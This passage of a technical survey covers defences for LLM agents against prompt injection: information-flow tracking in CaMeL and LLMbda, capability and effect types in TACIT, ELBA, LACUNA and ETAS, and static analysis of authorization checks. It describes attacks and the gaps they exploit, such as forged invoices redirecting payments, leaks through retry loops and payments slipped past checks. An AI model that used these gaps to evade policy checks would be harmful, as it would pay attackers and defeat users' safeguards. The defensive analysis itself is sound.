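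Garby and colleagues also noticed a simpler mistake in CaMeL, which treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program has inserted it into a string literal. In the invoice assistant, a program that inserted an invoice's account number into a string would get the number past the payee rule.

### A retry loop outside the interpreter

The other main leak comes through the retry loop, which restarts a failed program from outside the tracked interpreter and can reveal one bit of a secret per attempt.

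Most information-flow guarantees allow a run to leak one bit through whether it is refused. But the retry loop starts each attempt with clean labels, even though the attempt depends on how the last one ended. Each program in a sequence of retries can therefore leak a different binary digit of the balance.

CaMeL redacts error messages before returning them to the model that writes the code, which reduces the leak of untrusted data but has no formal guarantee. Running the retry loop inside the tracked interpreter would show how each new attempt depends on earlier errors, but it would also taint every attempt after the first failure, and the agent would soon be unable to act.

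In both leaks, CaMeL checked every tool call against its policy, as complete mediation requires, but the labels it used were wrong or had been reset.

### Labelled values and conversations in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which they could prove that the labels are correct. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language whose programs consist of functions and their application. In the basic version, a label is a subset of {U, S}, where U means untrusted and S means secret. The join of two labels is their union, and a value may flow wherever the destination's label includes the value's label.

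The conversation with the model is part of the program's state and also has a label. A program can send a message, receive a reply, fork the conversation (work in a temporary copy and then discard it) or clear it. LLMbda parses the reply as code and runs it. The interpreter also keeps a program-counter label, pc, which records what influenced the decision to run the current code. Code from a reply runs with the conversation's label as its pc, so if the conversation contains an untrusted email, everything that code computes is untrusted.

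Ordinary variables in LLMbda never change after their definition, which removes the variable leak. A programmer has to write something like

```
rich = if balance > 10000 then True else False
```

and the result carries the label S on either branch, because both branches run with a secret pc.

The conversation does change, so it needs a special rule:

```
to send a message with label n to a conversation with label c:
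    if pc ⊑ c:  add the message; the new label is c ⊔ n
    otherwise:  stop the run
```

Here ⊔ is the join. In one of the paper's examples, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, it then tells the model that x is true, and finally it asks for x. LLMbda stops the run at the second message. Raising the conversation's label at that point would not prevent a leak, because if the secret were false, the program would send no second message, the conversation would stay public, and the public answer "false" would reveal the secret. A program may still send secret data as long as the decision to send it is public, because then the label rises at the same point whatever the secret is. This "no-high-upgrade" rule comes from work by Austin and Flanagan in 2009.

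A program can create an isolated model at runtime, so isolation no longer has to be built into the architecture. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy and sends the untrusted text to it. The main conversation keeps its label, and the answer comes back as a labelled value.

### Noninterference for programs that can stop

Stopping a run can reveal a secret, and model replies are random, so the theorem has to allow for both. An observer at level m can see everything whose label flows to m. For each starting state, let μ(q) be the probability that the run finishes with visible outcome q. These probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run never finishes, for example because a check stopped it.

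Exact noninterference would require identical probabilities for any two starting states that look the same to the observer. Garby and colleagues ask for something weaker, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. It requires the two distributions to be compatible:

```
there is an ω with total at most 1 such that
μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every visible outcome q
```

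Suppose a program answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each when the balance is low. When the balance is high, it answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops. The two cases are compatible because an ω that gives 0.5 to each answer covers both. With a high balance, the program might have answered "no" if nothing had stopped it. If it instead answered "yes" with probability 0.8 when the balance was high, ω would need at least 0.8 for "yes" and at least 0.5 for "no". These add up to 1.3, but the total probability can't exceed 1, so the program would violate TIPNI.

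A definition that compares only the runs that finish would wrongly reject the first program. That program's finished runs always output "yes" when the balance is high, but only half the time when it is low. Garby and colleagues tried this definition before they found the right one.

TIPNI also limits how much a single run can leak. The statistical distance between the two distributions, which measures how well an observer could tell them apart, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the first example, both quantities are 0.25. For programs that always finish, TIPNI is the same as exact noninterference.

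To prove that every LLMbda program satisfies TIPNI, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs. As soon as a label rises above the observer's level, this version skips that part of the computation and returns an empty placeholder. Let ω₀ and ω₁ be its outcome distributions for the two starting states. The proof then comes down to one line:

```
μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁
```

The inequalities hold because skipping hidden work can only remove chances to get stuck, so each visible outcome becomes at least as likely. The equality holds because the skipping version never uses hidden data, and the two starting states differ only in hidden data. The probabilities in ω₀ add up to at most 1, so ω₀ is the ω that the definition requires. Smith and Alpízar earlier got a similar ω by deleting the secret parts of a program's text, but that does not work here because some of the code does not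 exist until the model writes it.

Lean has checked the proof, which covers every program, including agents that generate and run code. The proof assumes nothing about the model's replies, so, unlike most noninterference proofs, it still holds if the model is replaced. A separate theorem shows that the interpreter produces outcomes with exactly the probabilities in the definition. The interpreter is written in Lean, so the program that calls the model is the one the theorems describe.

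If the invoice assistant's account number passes a check for trusted labels, then different emails could have stopped the run but could not have changed the number, which influence estimates could not establish.

### Endorsement and what it cannot leak

A rule this strict would block data-dependent requests such as "pay whoever invoiced me today". LLMbda therefore has an explicit command for endorsement:

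```
endorse a value, with a given target label:
    new label = pc ⊔ (integrity of the target, secrecy of the value)
```

A label in the formula has two parts, trust and secrecy. Endorsement changes only the trust part, so a secret password remains secret after a program endorses it. The pc in the formula also prevents code that runs in an untrusted context from producing trusted values, even if an attacker gets an `endorse` command into that code.

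Garby and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem, called insulated TIPNI, for an observer who can see data at every level of trust but only up to a certain level of secrecy. TIPNI still holds for this observer whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses, so endorsement cannot leak secrets. The theorem does not guarantee integrity for programs that use endorsement. For example, a program that endorses the account number on a forged invoice will pay the forger. The same mathematics would cover the reverse case, in which a program deliberately releases secrets and the theorem protects integrity.

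Developers can limit endorsement with small wrapper functions. One accepts only values from a fixed list, much like the exception for small answers in FIDES:

```
w = endorse(name)
if w is in ["Acme", "Bolt"] then w else name
```

The order of the lines matters because if the program tested `name` first, the test would depend on untrusted data and the endorsement inside the branch would have no effect. A name not on the list keeps its untrusted label, so a later check can reject it.

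Chains of endorsements are more dangerous. Suppose a program endorses an email and then asks the model to write code based on it. That code runs in a trusted context, so its own endorsements have full effect. To prevent this, a second wrapper marks every endorsed value and stops the run if a program tries to endorse a marked value again. The parser rejects the raw command, so generated code must use the wrapper. Garby and colleagues do not formally state what either wrapper guarantees, but the existing theorems still hold when both are added.

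### The banking benchmark

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, to test whether an agent is still usable under such strict tracking. Its model first tests its program on mock data. In this stage, tools that would change something do nothing, and reading a file returns a placeholder. The model can retry until the program works, without seeing untrusted data. It then writes a final version, which runs on the real data. This mock stage replaces CaMeL's retry loop, which leaked information.

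They used AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine 16 user tasks with 9 injections. With 3 repetitions, that makes 432 attacked runs per model and 1,296 over three models. Randori resisted all but 2. The percentages of tasks completed without an attack were:

| | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 62.5 | 54.2 |
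| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 | not tested | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 | not tested | 37.5 |

Randori, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without policies and much better than CaMeL with them. The comparison is not quite fair, because Randori's tools enforce only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly. Endorsement explains part of the difference, since Randori lost 10 to 13 points without it. The margins of error are also large, about 20 points either way, because there were only 16 tasks.

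Both successful attacks were runs of the same case with GPT-5.2. The user asks the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the injection replaces the file's contents with a payment request from the attacker. The agent endorses the file because the user told it to act on the file. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate task fail. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model.

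The benchmark is less demanding than its 1,296 runs suggest. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and injection, the attack needs a tool call or file that a program for the user's task would not normally include, so planning in advance is usually enough to defeat it. Even with policies off, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. The test is therefore better evidence of the policies' drawbacks than of the attacks they would prevent.

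### What the Lean proofs leave out

In LLMbda, a tool is a pure function that takes a record of the world and returns a new one. For the AgentDojo benchmark, `send_money` adds an entry to a list of transactions, and Python code copies the new record back into the benchmark. A real bank would need code that carries out the transfer. The theorems don't cover that code, which could send the wrong amount or contact the bank twice. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they assume all data sources are inside the program, and they name interaction with external tools as a limitation.

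The trusted base also includes the code that contacts the LLM over the network. The theorem about the interpreter's probabilities treats each reply as a random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. The formal model also leaves out running time, which Tallam and Miller list among CaMeL's possible leaks. TIPNI compares only the results of a run.

The LLMbda calculus does not decide where checks belong, which is its most important gap for complete mediation. Its `assert` command stops the run if a value's label is too restrictive, but each tool's author must put the command in the right place, and whoever connects a data source must give it the right label. A payment tool with no check is a valid LLMbda program and satisfies every theorem.

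Randori's own tools show how easily a policy can omit a necessary check. In the paper's list of policies, `send_money` requires a trusted recipient, but `schedule_transaction`, which sets up a future payment, requires only a trusted amount. A program could take an account number from a forged invoice and schedule a payment to it without any endorsement, because no policy would check the number's label, even though the label would be correct.

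## Types that leave unchecked effects impossible to write

A type system can rule out a missing check like the one in Randori's scheduled payments. A type describes what an expression produces, such as a number or text, and a compiler rejects any program whose types do not match. If the payment function requires a value that only the policy check can create, a program that skips the check does not compile, so it never runs. This requires the agent to write typed code instead of issuing tool calls.

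### Capabilities in Scala's types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which the agent sends code written in the programming language Scala 3 to a server over MCP. The server runs the code only if it compiles.

The code can reach files, the network and other programs only through capabilities, here meaning unforgeable values and not CaMeL's labels. An experimental Scala feature called capture checking adds a capture set to each type. This is a list of the capabilities that a value of that type may use. For functions that take a text and return nothing, with a file capability `f`, the types look like this:

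```
String ->{f} Unit      may use f
String => Unit         may use any capability
String -> Unit         may use none (a pure function)
```

The compiler infers the capture set from the function's body. The set must include every capability the function could use, though it may also include some that the function never uses.

TACIT relies on pure functions to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it receives the contents in a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. It can transform them only with `map`, which accepts only pure functions:

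```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)            compiles
secret.map(text => { f.write(text); text })     does not compile
```

The second function uses `f`, so it is not pure. The result of `map` is wrapped again. If the program prints it, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real contents on a separate channel. To summarise a secret contract, the program can pass the wrapped text to a trusted local model, whose answer also comes back wrapped. The cloud model that writes the program never receives the text. TACIT checks what the code can do with the data before the program runs, whereas CaMeL follows labels on the data during the run.

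Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. A program that needs files calls `requestFileSystem` with a folder and a block of code, and the file capability is valid only inside that block. If the agent tries to keep the capability by returning a function that reads a file later, the program does not compile, because the function's type would include the capability and the block's result type cannot. Permissions therefore cannot outlast their purpose, as *AgentBouncer*'s stored verdicts can. The types do not check that each path lies inside the folder, so the library checks this at run time.

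### Three properties, and a bank without a capability

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the agent's language:

- Capability safety: a program can neither forge a capability nor drop one from a type.
- Capability completeness: capabilities regulate every effect that matters for safety, except those that the runtime can contain.
- Local purity: a type can state that a piece of code uses only certain capabilities, or none.

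Full Scala lacks the first property. A program can use a cast to assert that a value has a different type, or use reflection to look up functions by name while it runs. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in safe mode, a restricted version of the language with six rules:

1. The code contains no unchecked casts or pattern matches.
2. It uses nothing from the compiler's module of unsafe features.
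3. It contains no annotations that switch off checks.
4. It does not use reflection at run time.
5. The compiler tracks all capabilities and all changes to stored data, and types state whether a value can be missing.
6. The code uses global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves.

Safe mode still allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because almost any operation can cause one. An exception could carry a secret out of `map`, so the runtime contains this effect by catching the exception and turning it into an ordinary value, which it can wrap.

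Capability completeness is the property closest to complete mediation, and the compiler cannot check it. If a library author forgets to require a capability for some effect, the compiler treats code with that effect as pure. TACIT's interface for the banking tasks in AgentDojo has such a gap:

```
readFile(path: String): Classified[String]
sendMoney(recipient: String, amount: Double,
          subject: String, date: String): MessageResult
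```

`sendMoney` accepts any text as the recipient and requires no capability. Judging by these signatures, a program can call it inside `map`, and the agent's instructions confirm that side effects there run immediately. The agent could therefore write:

```
readFile("invoice.txt").map(text =>
    sendMoney(prompt("Find the account number: " + text),
              900, "Invoice", today))
```

Here `prompt` queries an auxiliary model. The program pays whatever account number the invoice contains, which breaks the payee rule, but the compiler accepts it. The interface keeps the invoice secret from the cloud model but does not restrict payments.

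### TACIT's test results

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 malicious requests, some written as if from an authority such as a system administrator. They ran the resulting 131 trials twice per model, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text.

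| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, typed secrets | 100% | 100% |
| Trials without a leak, plain secrets | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, typed secrets | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, plain secrets | 83.3% | 88.3% |

With plain secrets, most of the successful attacks were malicious requests. They succeeded 8 times out of 11 against MiniMax and twice against Sonnet, while only 3 of the 240 injection trials leaked anything. Sonnet's low completion rate with plain secrets may be due to the set-up, since the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

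On AgentDojo, with two other models, one of 1,926 attacks counted as a success under the benchmark's scoring. In that attack, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had planted another hotel's name. None of the 288 banking attacks succeeded, although the types do not restrict payees. Hiding file contents from the model that writes the code, as in the dual-LLM pattern, probably protected against those attacks. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 48% to 69% of tasks in the four settings, compared with CaMeL's published 63% to 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each system did better in two settings.

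Writing Scala did not otherwise make the agents less capable. On τ²-bench, three models each solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. Compiler errors forced retries for 0.3% to 7.9% of their programs, with an average of 1.1 to 1.4 retries for each affected program. But the published signatures of the airline and shop tools require no capabilities, so this result mainly shows that models can write typed Scala. SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, is a better test because the agent needed capabilities to read files and run commands. MiniMax fixed 125 bugs under TACIT and 130 with ordinary tools.

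### Effect types and hidden constructors in ELBA

To enforce the payee rule, the types have to restrict both the act of paying and the account number. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) do both in *Language-Based Agent Control* with ELBA, a Haskell library. In Haskell, a computation's type shows whether it can have side effects, and anything that touches files or the network has a type that begins with `IO`. Suppose a web calculator asks an agent for a program of type `Int`, a whole number, and a visitor types "delete all files, then compute the factorial of 5". A program that deletes files has an `IO` type rather than `Int`, so the compiler rejects it.

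A developer can also define a narrower effect type. In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The library defines an effect type, `BibIO`, with only three operations: search DBLP, fetch an entry, and append an entry to a file. A fetched entry has the type `Trusted Bib`, and the program can append only entries of this type. The library hides the constructor, the function that creates `Trusted` values, so the agent's program can get a `Trusted Bib` only by fetching an entry.

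The agent has to produce a program of type `BibIO ()`, where the empty brackets mean the program returns no result. It can use any pure code to sort and filter entries, but it cannot write an invented entry, because it cannot create a `Trusted Bib`, and it cannot use Haskell's standard function for writing files, because that function has an `IO` type. Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with an ordinary web-search agent on 100 topics. None of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, while 19 of the other agent's 1,002 did.

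### An invoice payment that needs a check to compile

The same two techniques work for the invoice assistant. Suppose its library offers the agent these functions, where `::` means "has the type":

```
readEmail    :: String -> PayIO String
lookupPayee  :: String -> PayIO Payee             reads the address book
approve      :: Payee -> Euros -> PayIO Approved  checks the spending limit
transfer     :: Approved -> PayIO ()              contacts the bank
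```

The library hides the constructors of `PayIO`, `Payee` and `Approved`. If a payment would break the 2,000-euro limit, `approve` stops the run. Another function could create a `Payee` from an account number after finding that number in the user's request.

The agent must produce a program of type `PayIO ()`. This one compiles:

```
do invoice  <- readEmail "latest invoice from Acme"
   acme     <- lookupPayee "Acme"
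   approved <- approve acme (amountIn invoice)
   transfer approved
```

The agent writes `amountIn` itself, as a pure function that finds the amount in a text. If it also writes `accountIn` to find an account number, it still can't pay that account. These attempts to avoid the check all fail to compile:

| Attempt | Type error |
|---|---|
| `approve (accountIn invoice) 900` | a text where the function needs a `Payee` |
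| `transfer acme` | a `Payee` where the function needs an `Approved` |
| `writeFile "addresses.csv" newEntry` | an `IO` effect in a `PayIO` program |
| `system "sh pay-bolt.sh"` | an `IO` effect in a `PayIO` program |

The last two lines cover the assistant's riskiest tools. The agent can neither add a payee by overwriting the address book nor reach the bank through a shell.

The types also catch some of the developer's mistakes. If `transfer` is the only function that holds the bank credentials, a function added later for scheduled payments also has to obtain an `Approved` value. Randori's missing check would then be a compiler error.

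There is still a loophole, because this program compiles too:

```
do approved <- approve acme 900
   transfer approved
   transfer approved
```

A program that uses the same `Approved` value twice can make two payments after one check, which violates the identity obligation. The library can prevent this by marking each `Approved` value as spent, as *Agenra* does. Another option is linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once. Zhou and colleagues mention them as a possible extension for one-time authorisations.

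The types guarantee only that each transfer has passed through `approve`. An `approve` function that accepted every payment would have the same type and would still compile, so somebody has to verify the function's code.

### Sub-agents and a proof for all of them

An agent often needs to read something before deciding what to do next. In ELBA, the generated program can call `agent` again and include what it has read in the new prompt. The surrounding code determines the new agent's type. Inside a `PayIO` program, a sub-agent must produce either another `PayIO` program or a result of a stricter type, such as `Int`. An injected email can therefore influence a sub-agent's code without giving that code any new effects.

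Zhou and colleagues prove that agent calls do not weaken a language's guarantees. Suppose the type system guarantees some property for every ordinary program of type t. The theorem states that the property also holds for every program of type t that contains agent calls. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of the answer and runs the answer only if the check succeeds.
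2. Do the same for any agent calls inside the answer. This process ends because each call has a limit on the depth of further calls.
3. The resulting program has no agent calls, but it has the same type and makes the same tool calls, so the original guarantee applies to it.

The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the theorem holds whatever code the model writes. The theorem also covers hyperproperties such as noninterference. But it only carries over guarantees that already exist, so a developer still has to show that types such as `PayIO` enforce the intended policy.

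ELBA uses LIO, an established Haskell library for information-flow control, to enforce policies that depend on data unavailable at compile time. Each LIO computation has a current label that rises as the computation reads data, like the conversation's label in FIDES, and LIO stops the run before a write that the label does not permit. A program can also run a sub-agent in isolation and receive its answer as a separately labelled value. Unlike the isolated model in FIDES, this sub-agent can use any tool that its current label allows. Because these checks happen at run time, a program that compiles can still fail one.

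### The forced-injection test

Zhou and colleagues tested the LIO policies on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which pair 21 user tasks with 5 attacks to make 105 combinations. All four models resisted every attack even without policies, so the standard test could not show whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues then changed ELBA to simulate the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent was about to receive data containing an injection, ELBA replaced the sub-agent's entire prompt with that data, so the attacker's text became its task. They ran the 105 combinations seven times, for 735 runs per model.

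| | Attacks resisted, with policies | Attacks resisted, without | Tasks completed, with policies | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The benchmark had scored 29 of the runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed each of these runs, found no violations, and counted them as resisted attacks.

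ELBA's policies reduced task completion from 67–76% to 40–48%. An agent that reads untrusted data keeps only the privileges of that data's source, which also blocks legitimate work. The loss comes more from the policies than from typed code, since compiler errors caused an average of only 0.13 retries per run. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. But ELBA took about three times as long because it queries the model again as new data arrives.

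### Programs that fail before they start

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places the agent call inside a Scala program. When the program reaches `agent[T](task)`, a model writes code for that spot, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and functions visible at that point, so the developer sets the agent's permissions by choosing where to put the call. For example, if no network capability is visible there, the agent's code can't use the network.

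The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one example, an agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code subtracts the 50 but returns text. An ordinary Python agent would change the balance before the error appeared. In LACUNA the balance is still 100, because none of the code has run. A retry after a type error therefore cannot pay an invoice twice. A retry could still do so if the code compiled and then failed halfway, for example because the bank's confirmation never arrived.

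LACUNA's results suggest that typed code can be harder for cheaper models than TACIT's tests indicate. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 89% of the programs that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for one group of telephone-service tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected only 8.6% of DeepSeek's programs, and DeepSeek averaged 0.7 retries per question.

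Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues point out that the types do not stop an attacker from making the model misuse a capability the developer has granted. If `transfer` and `approve` are visible where the invoice assistant only has to summarise emails, an injected email could still cause a payment to a known supplier. LACUNA also needs safe mode. Without it, code needs no capability to use reflection or launch external programs, so capability completeness fails.

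### The order of effects in ETAS

Some policies concern the order of effects across a whole program. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language whose compiler checks such policies. In its example, an agent proposes a change to a software repository, and a person must approve the change before the program applies it.

ETAS keeps two records for each function. The effect row lists the effects that the function can pass on to its caller, and the request summary describes which effects it may request and in what order. When a developer tests the program with a handler, a piece of code that intercepts an effect and simulates it, a simulated write disappears from the row but stays in the summary. In most languages with effect types, the write would disappear from the function's type, so an unapproved write could go unnoticed in testing and then run for real in production.

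Let g stand for a request for approval and w for a request to write. The program's summary and the rule are:

```
program:   g, then either nothing or w
rule:      nothing, or g followed by any sequence of g and w
```

The compiler turns the rule into a finite-state machine and computes which of the machine's states the program can reach. If every possible sequence of requests obeys the rule, the program needs no run-time monitor for that rule. If every complete sequence breaks the rule, the compiler rejects the program. If only some complete sequences break it, the program compiles, but a monitor checks each request at run time.

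This comes close to a static proof of complete mediation, but the rule accepts g, w, w, in which two writes follow a single request for approval. It also requires only that the program ask for approval, not that anyone give it. The program tests the reply with an ordinary `if`, and the host system has to check separately that the person agreed to this particular change.

Tan and colleagues prove that requests ETAS admits always obey the rule and that actual effects stay within the effect row. They assume that no external effect bypasses the checked operations, so the interception obligation remains unproven. In a small test, the compiler accepted two correct programs and rejected four faulty variants, including one that asked for approval only after the write.

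### Everything the types depend on

For code that an agent writes, types can replace much of the interception assumption with a compiler check. The guarantee still has a large trusted base:

- The compiler must be correct. Capture checking has computer-checked soundness proofs for its core, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own.
- The runtime must execute the compiled code faithfully and carry out checks such as the one on file paths.
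- The library must require the right types for every effect and must do what its types suggest. TACIT's shared part has about 1,000 lines, and each new set of tools needs its own interface, often a few hundred lines long.
- Some library code breaks the rules of safe mode, and its author marks it `@assumeSafe` by hand. An example is a cache that secretly stores earlier results. The compiler accepts the mark without proof.
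- The local model that reads classified text must not reuse it in later answers.

TACIT also lets a program run only external commands from an approved list, but its types do not describe what a command does once it starts. One example in TACIT's documentation approves `python`, which can run any script. Odersky and colleagues recommend approving only specific safe commands, such as `git diff`, and adding a sandbox. Unless `run_shell` is removed from the invoice assistant, any command it runs may contact the bank without an `Approved` value.

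TACIT checks only the code that an agent submits to it, so an agent that also has an ordinary shell tool can avoid the types. ELBA covers more because the developer also writes the surrounding application in Haskell. But a Haskell program's entry point has an `IO` type, so the code there can contact the bank directly and has to be small enough to inspect. Most agent frameworks use Python, which does not check types before a program runs, so their developers would have to move the agent's actions into another language to get these guarantees.

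## Static analysis of existing agent programs

Static analysis can look for missing checks in existing Python and TypeScript agents without modifying them. It follows the paths from a program's entry point to each sink, a point where the program uses data to take a consequential action, and looks for a suitable policy check on each one.

### The condition on every path

Suppose a sink sends `amount` to `payee`. To show complete mediation at this sink, an analysis must show that every path from the entry to it contains a check for which four things hold:

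1. The check examined the same operation on the same object with the same arguments.
2. The check succeeded, so the path continues along the branch for approved actions.
3. Nothing changed the object or the arguments between the check and the sink.
4. No earlier action on the path already used up the approval.

A dataflow analysis can test this by working out, for each point n in the program, which approvals are in force there on every path:

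```
before(entry) = { }
before(n) = intersection of after(p), over all points p that can lead to n
after(n)  = (before(n) − approvals that n cancels) ∪ approvals that n grants
```

The success branch of a check grants an approval for particular arguments. Reassigning `payee` or `amount` cancels the approval, and so does making the payment. The analysis starts by assuming that every approval is in force everywhere except at the entry, then applies the equations repeatedly until nothing changes. This process ends because the sets of approvals only shrink. The sink passes if `before(sink)` contains an approval for its arguments. The equations use an intersection because a single unchecked path breaks the guarantee.

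The result is sound only if the analysis includes every point that can lead to n. That requires a complete call graph, a map of which functions can call which others.

### A ten-line agent, written two ways

Here is a small version of the invoice assistant in Python. The function `allowed` looks up the account number in the address book and checks the spending limit.

```
 1  def run(request):
 2      history = [request]
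 3      while True:
 4          call = model(history)
 5          if call.name == "done": return call.text
 6          if call.name == "read_email": history.append(read_email(call.query))
 7          if call.name == "send_money":
 8              payee, amount = call.payee, call.amount
 9              if allowed(payee, amount):
10                  send_money(payee, amount)
```

The only sink is line 10, which is reachable only through the success branch of line 9. That branch grants an approval for `payee` and `amount`, and neither changes before the payment. The program therefore passes, provided the functions it calls contain no other route to the bank. The analysis needs no summary of how data flows through the model, because the check runs before the payment whatever `model` returns.

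Small changes would break the condition. If line 9 called `allowed` but ignored the result, the payment would go through even if the check failed. If a developer added a retry after line 10 for payments that time out, the second attempt would reuse an approval that the first had already used.

Many agents look up their tools by name instead:

```
 1  TOOLS = {}
 2  def tool(f): TOOLS[f.__name__] = f; return f
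 3  @tool
 4  def read_email(query): return mailbox.search(query)
 5  @tool
 6  def send_money(payee, amount): return bank.transfer(payee, amount)
 7  def run(request):
 8      call = model([request])
 9      if call.name != "send_money" or allowed(**call.args):
10          return TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)
```

The `@tool` marker adds each function to a table, and line 10 calls the function listed under the name the model chose. An analysis that searches for direct calls to `send_money` finds none, so it reports no problem, even if someone deletes the check from line 9.

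A more cautious analysis assumes that line 10 can call any function in the table. It then reports a path on which the name is not `send_money`, so line 9 skips the check, but line 10 calls `send_money` anyway. That path is impossible in this program, so the alarm is false. To rule it out, the analysis has to establish that the table holds `send_money` only under that name.

The alarm would be correct if another file added `TOOLS["pay"] = send_money`, perhaps to support an older name for the tool. The model could then request `pay` and send money without a check. A developer can avoid this problem by moving the check into `send_money`, directly before `bank.transfer`. The check then runs whichever name the model requests, although the analysis still has to find any other code that calls `bank.transfer`.

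### Authorization hooks in the Linux kernel

Operating-system researchers faced this problem more than twenty years ago. The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework lets an administrator choose the kernel's access policy. Developers placed its hooks, which call the chosen policy, by hand at many points deep in the kernel's code. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) tested whether a hook comes before every operation on important kernel objects such as files, sockets and shared memory.

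CQUAL is a tool that adds extra type labels to C programs. The researchers gave each object the initial label `unchecked` and required `checked` in any function that reads or writes the object's fields. A hook changes the label to `checked`. If an object can reach such a function without passing a hook, the labels conflict and CQUAL reports an error. The `Approved` type in the invoice library works on the same principle, but here scripts added the labels to millions of lines of existing code that was not written for them.

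CQUAL gave a variable the same label throughout its scope, so the scripts created a new variable after each hook and used it in the lines below. This substitution is valid only if no path bypasses the hook or jumps back from below it to above it. A modified compiler checked both conditions, and the researchers handled the few exceptions by hand.

CQUAL reported 524 errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, 431 of them in networking. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialise an object or count references to it, which need no authorization. Listing such functions as safe reduced the number of errors to 126.

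At least one error, in the code for locking files, was exploitable. A program refers to an open file by a number. The kernel looked up the file behind the number and checked it, but then passed on the number instead of the file, and a later function looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, another thread could make the number refer to a different file. The hook would then approve one file and the kernel would lock another, possibly one that the login program needed to lock. An agent harness has the same flaw if it checks the account number in an address-book entry and then reads the entry again to make the payment.

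The same group had also built tools that monitor the running kernel, which Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) describe in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*. These tools would probably have missed the locking flaw, because harmless test programs do not switch files between the two lookups.

A hook can also perform the wrong check. To delete a file, a program needs permission to traverse the directory, to write to it and to remove entries from it. Zhang and colleagues could give each kind of check its own label, so that performing one did not count as performing all three. They compiled the lists of required checks by observing the running kernel.

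The researchers say they verified complete mediation for the chosen objects, but their result falls short of a proof. The analysis ignored global variables, which make up less than 2% of those objects. It could also miss an unchecked object that the code took from a field of another structure, because CQUAL assumed such an object had whatever label the context required. The researchers also assumed that operations on the chosen types cover all the ways to reach the protected resources.

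Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux*, examined paths instead of types. They wanted to know whether a monitor that relies on LSM hooks can miss a flow of information. Their condition for each system call is:

```
P = paths that cause a flow and contain no hook
I = paths that can never run
complete mediation holds if and only if P ⊆ I
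```

An extension to the compiler collects the branch conditions along each path in P, and a solver tests whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the path is impossible. Because a loop creates infinitely many paths, the analysis examines only paths without repeated cycles and discards the facts it has collected about any variable that the loop changes, so its conclusion holds for any number of repetitions.

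Of 38 system calls, 31 passed, including the usual ones for reading and writing files. Three had no hook: `tee`, which copies data between pipes, and two calls for message queues. The other four had at least one path without a hook. The analysis also found possible paths without a hook in three of the calls that passed, but the researchers judged that these caused no real flow.

This method could eliminate the false alarm in the second version of the agent if it were given the table's contents. Its weak point is the definition of P, because the researchers could find the hooks automatically but had to use rules of thumb to decide which instructions cause a flow. P would therefore omit any path to an instruction they overlooked. They also left shared memory, memory-mapped files and simultaneous flows for later work.

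Missing hooks continued to appear after the 2002 analysis. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (Efremov and Shchepetkov, 2020) cites reports of missing or bypassed hooks from 2005, 2006 and 2016, though some of the affected code may have been added after that analysis.

### Four tools for agent code

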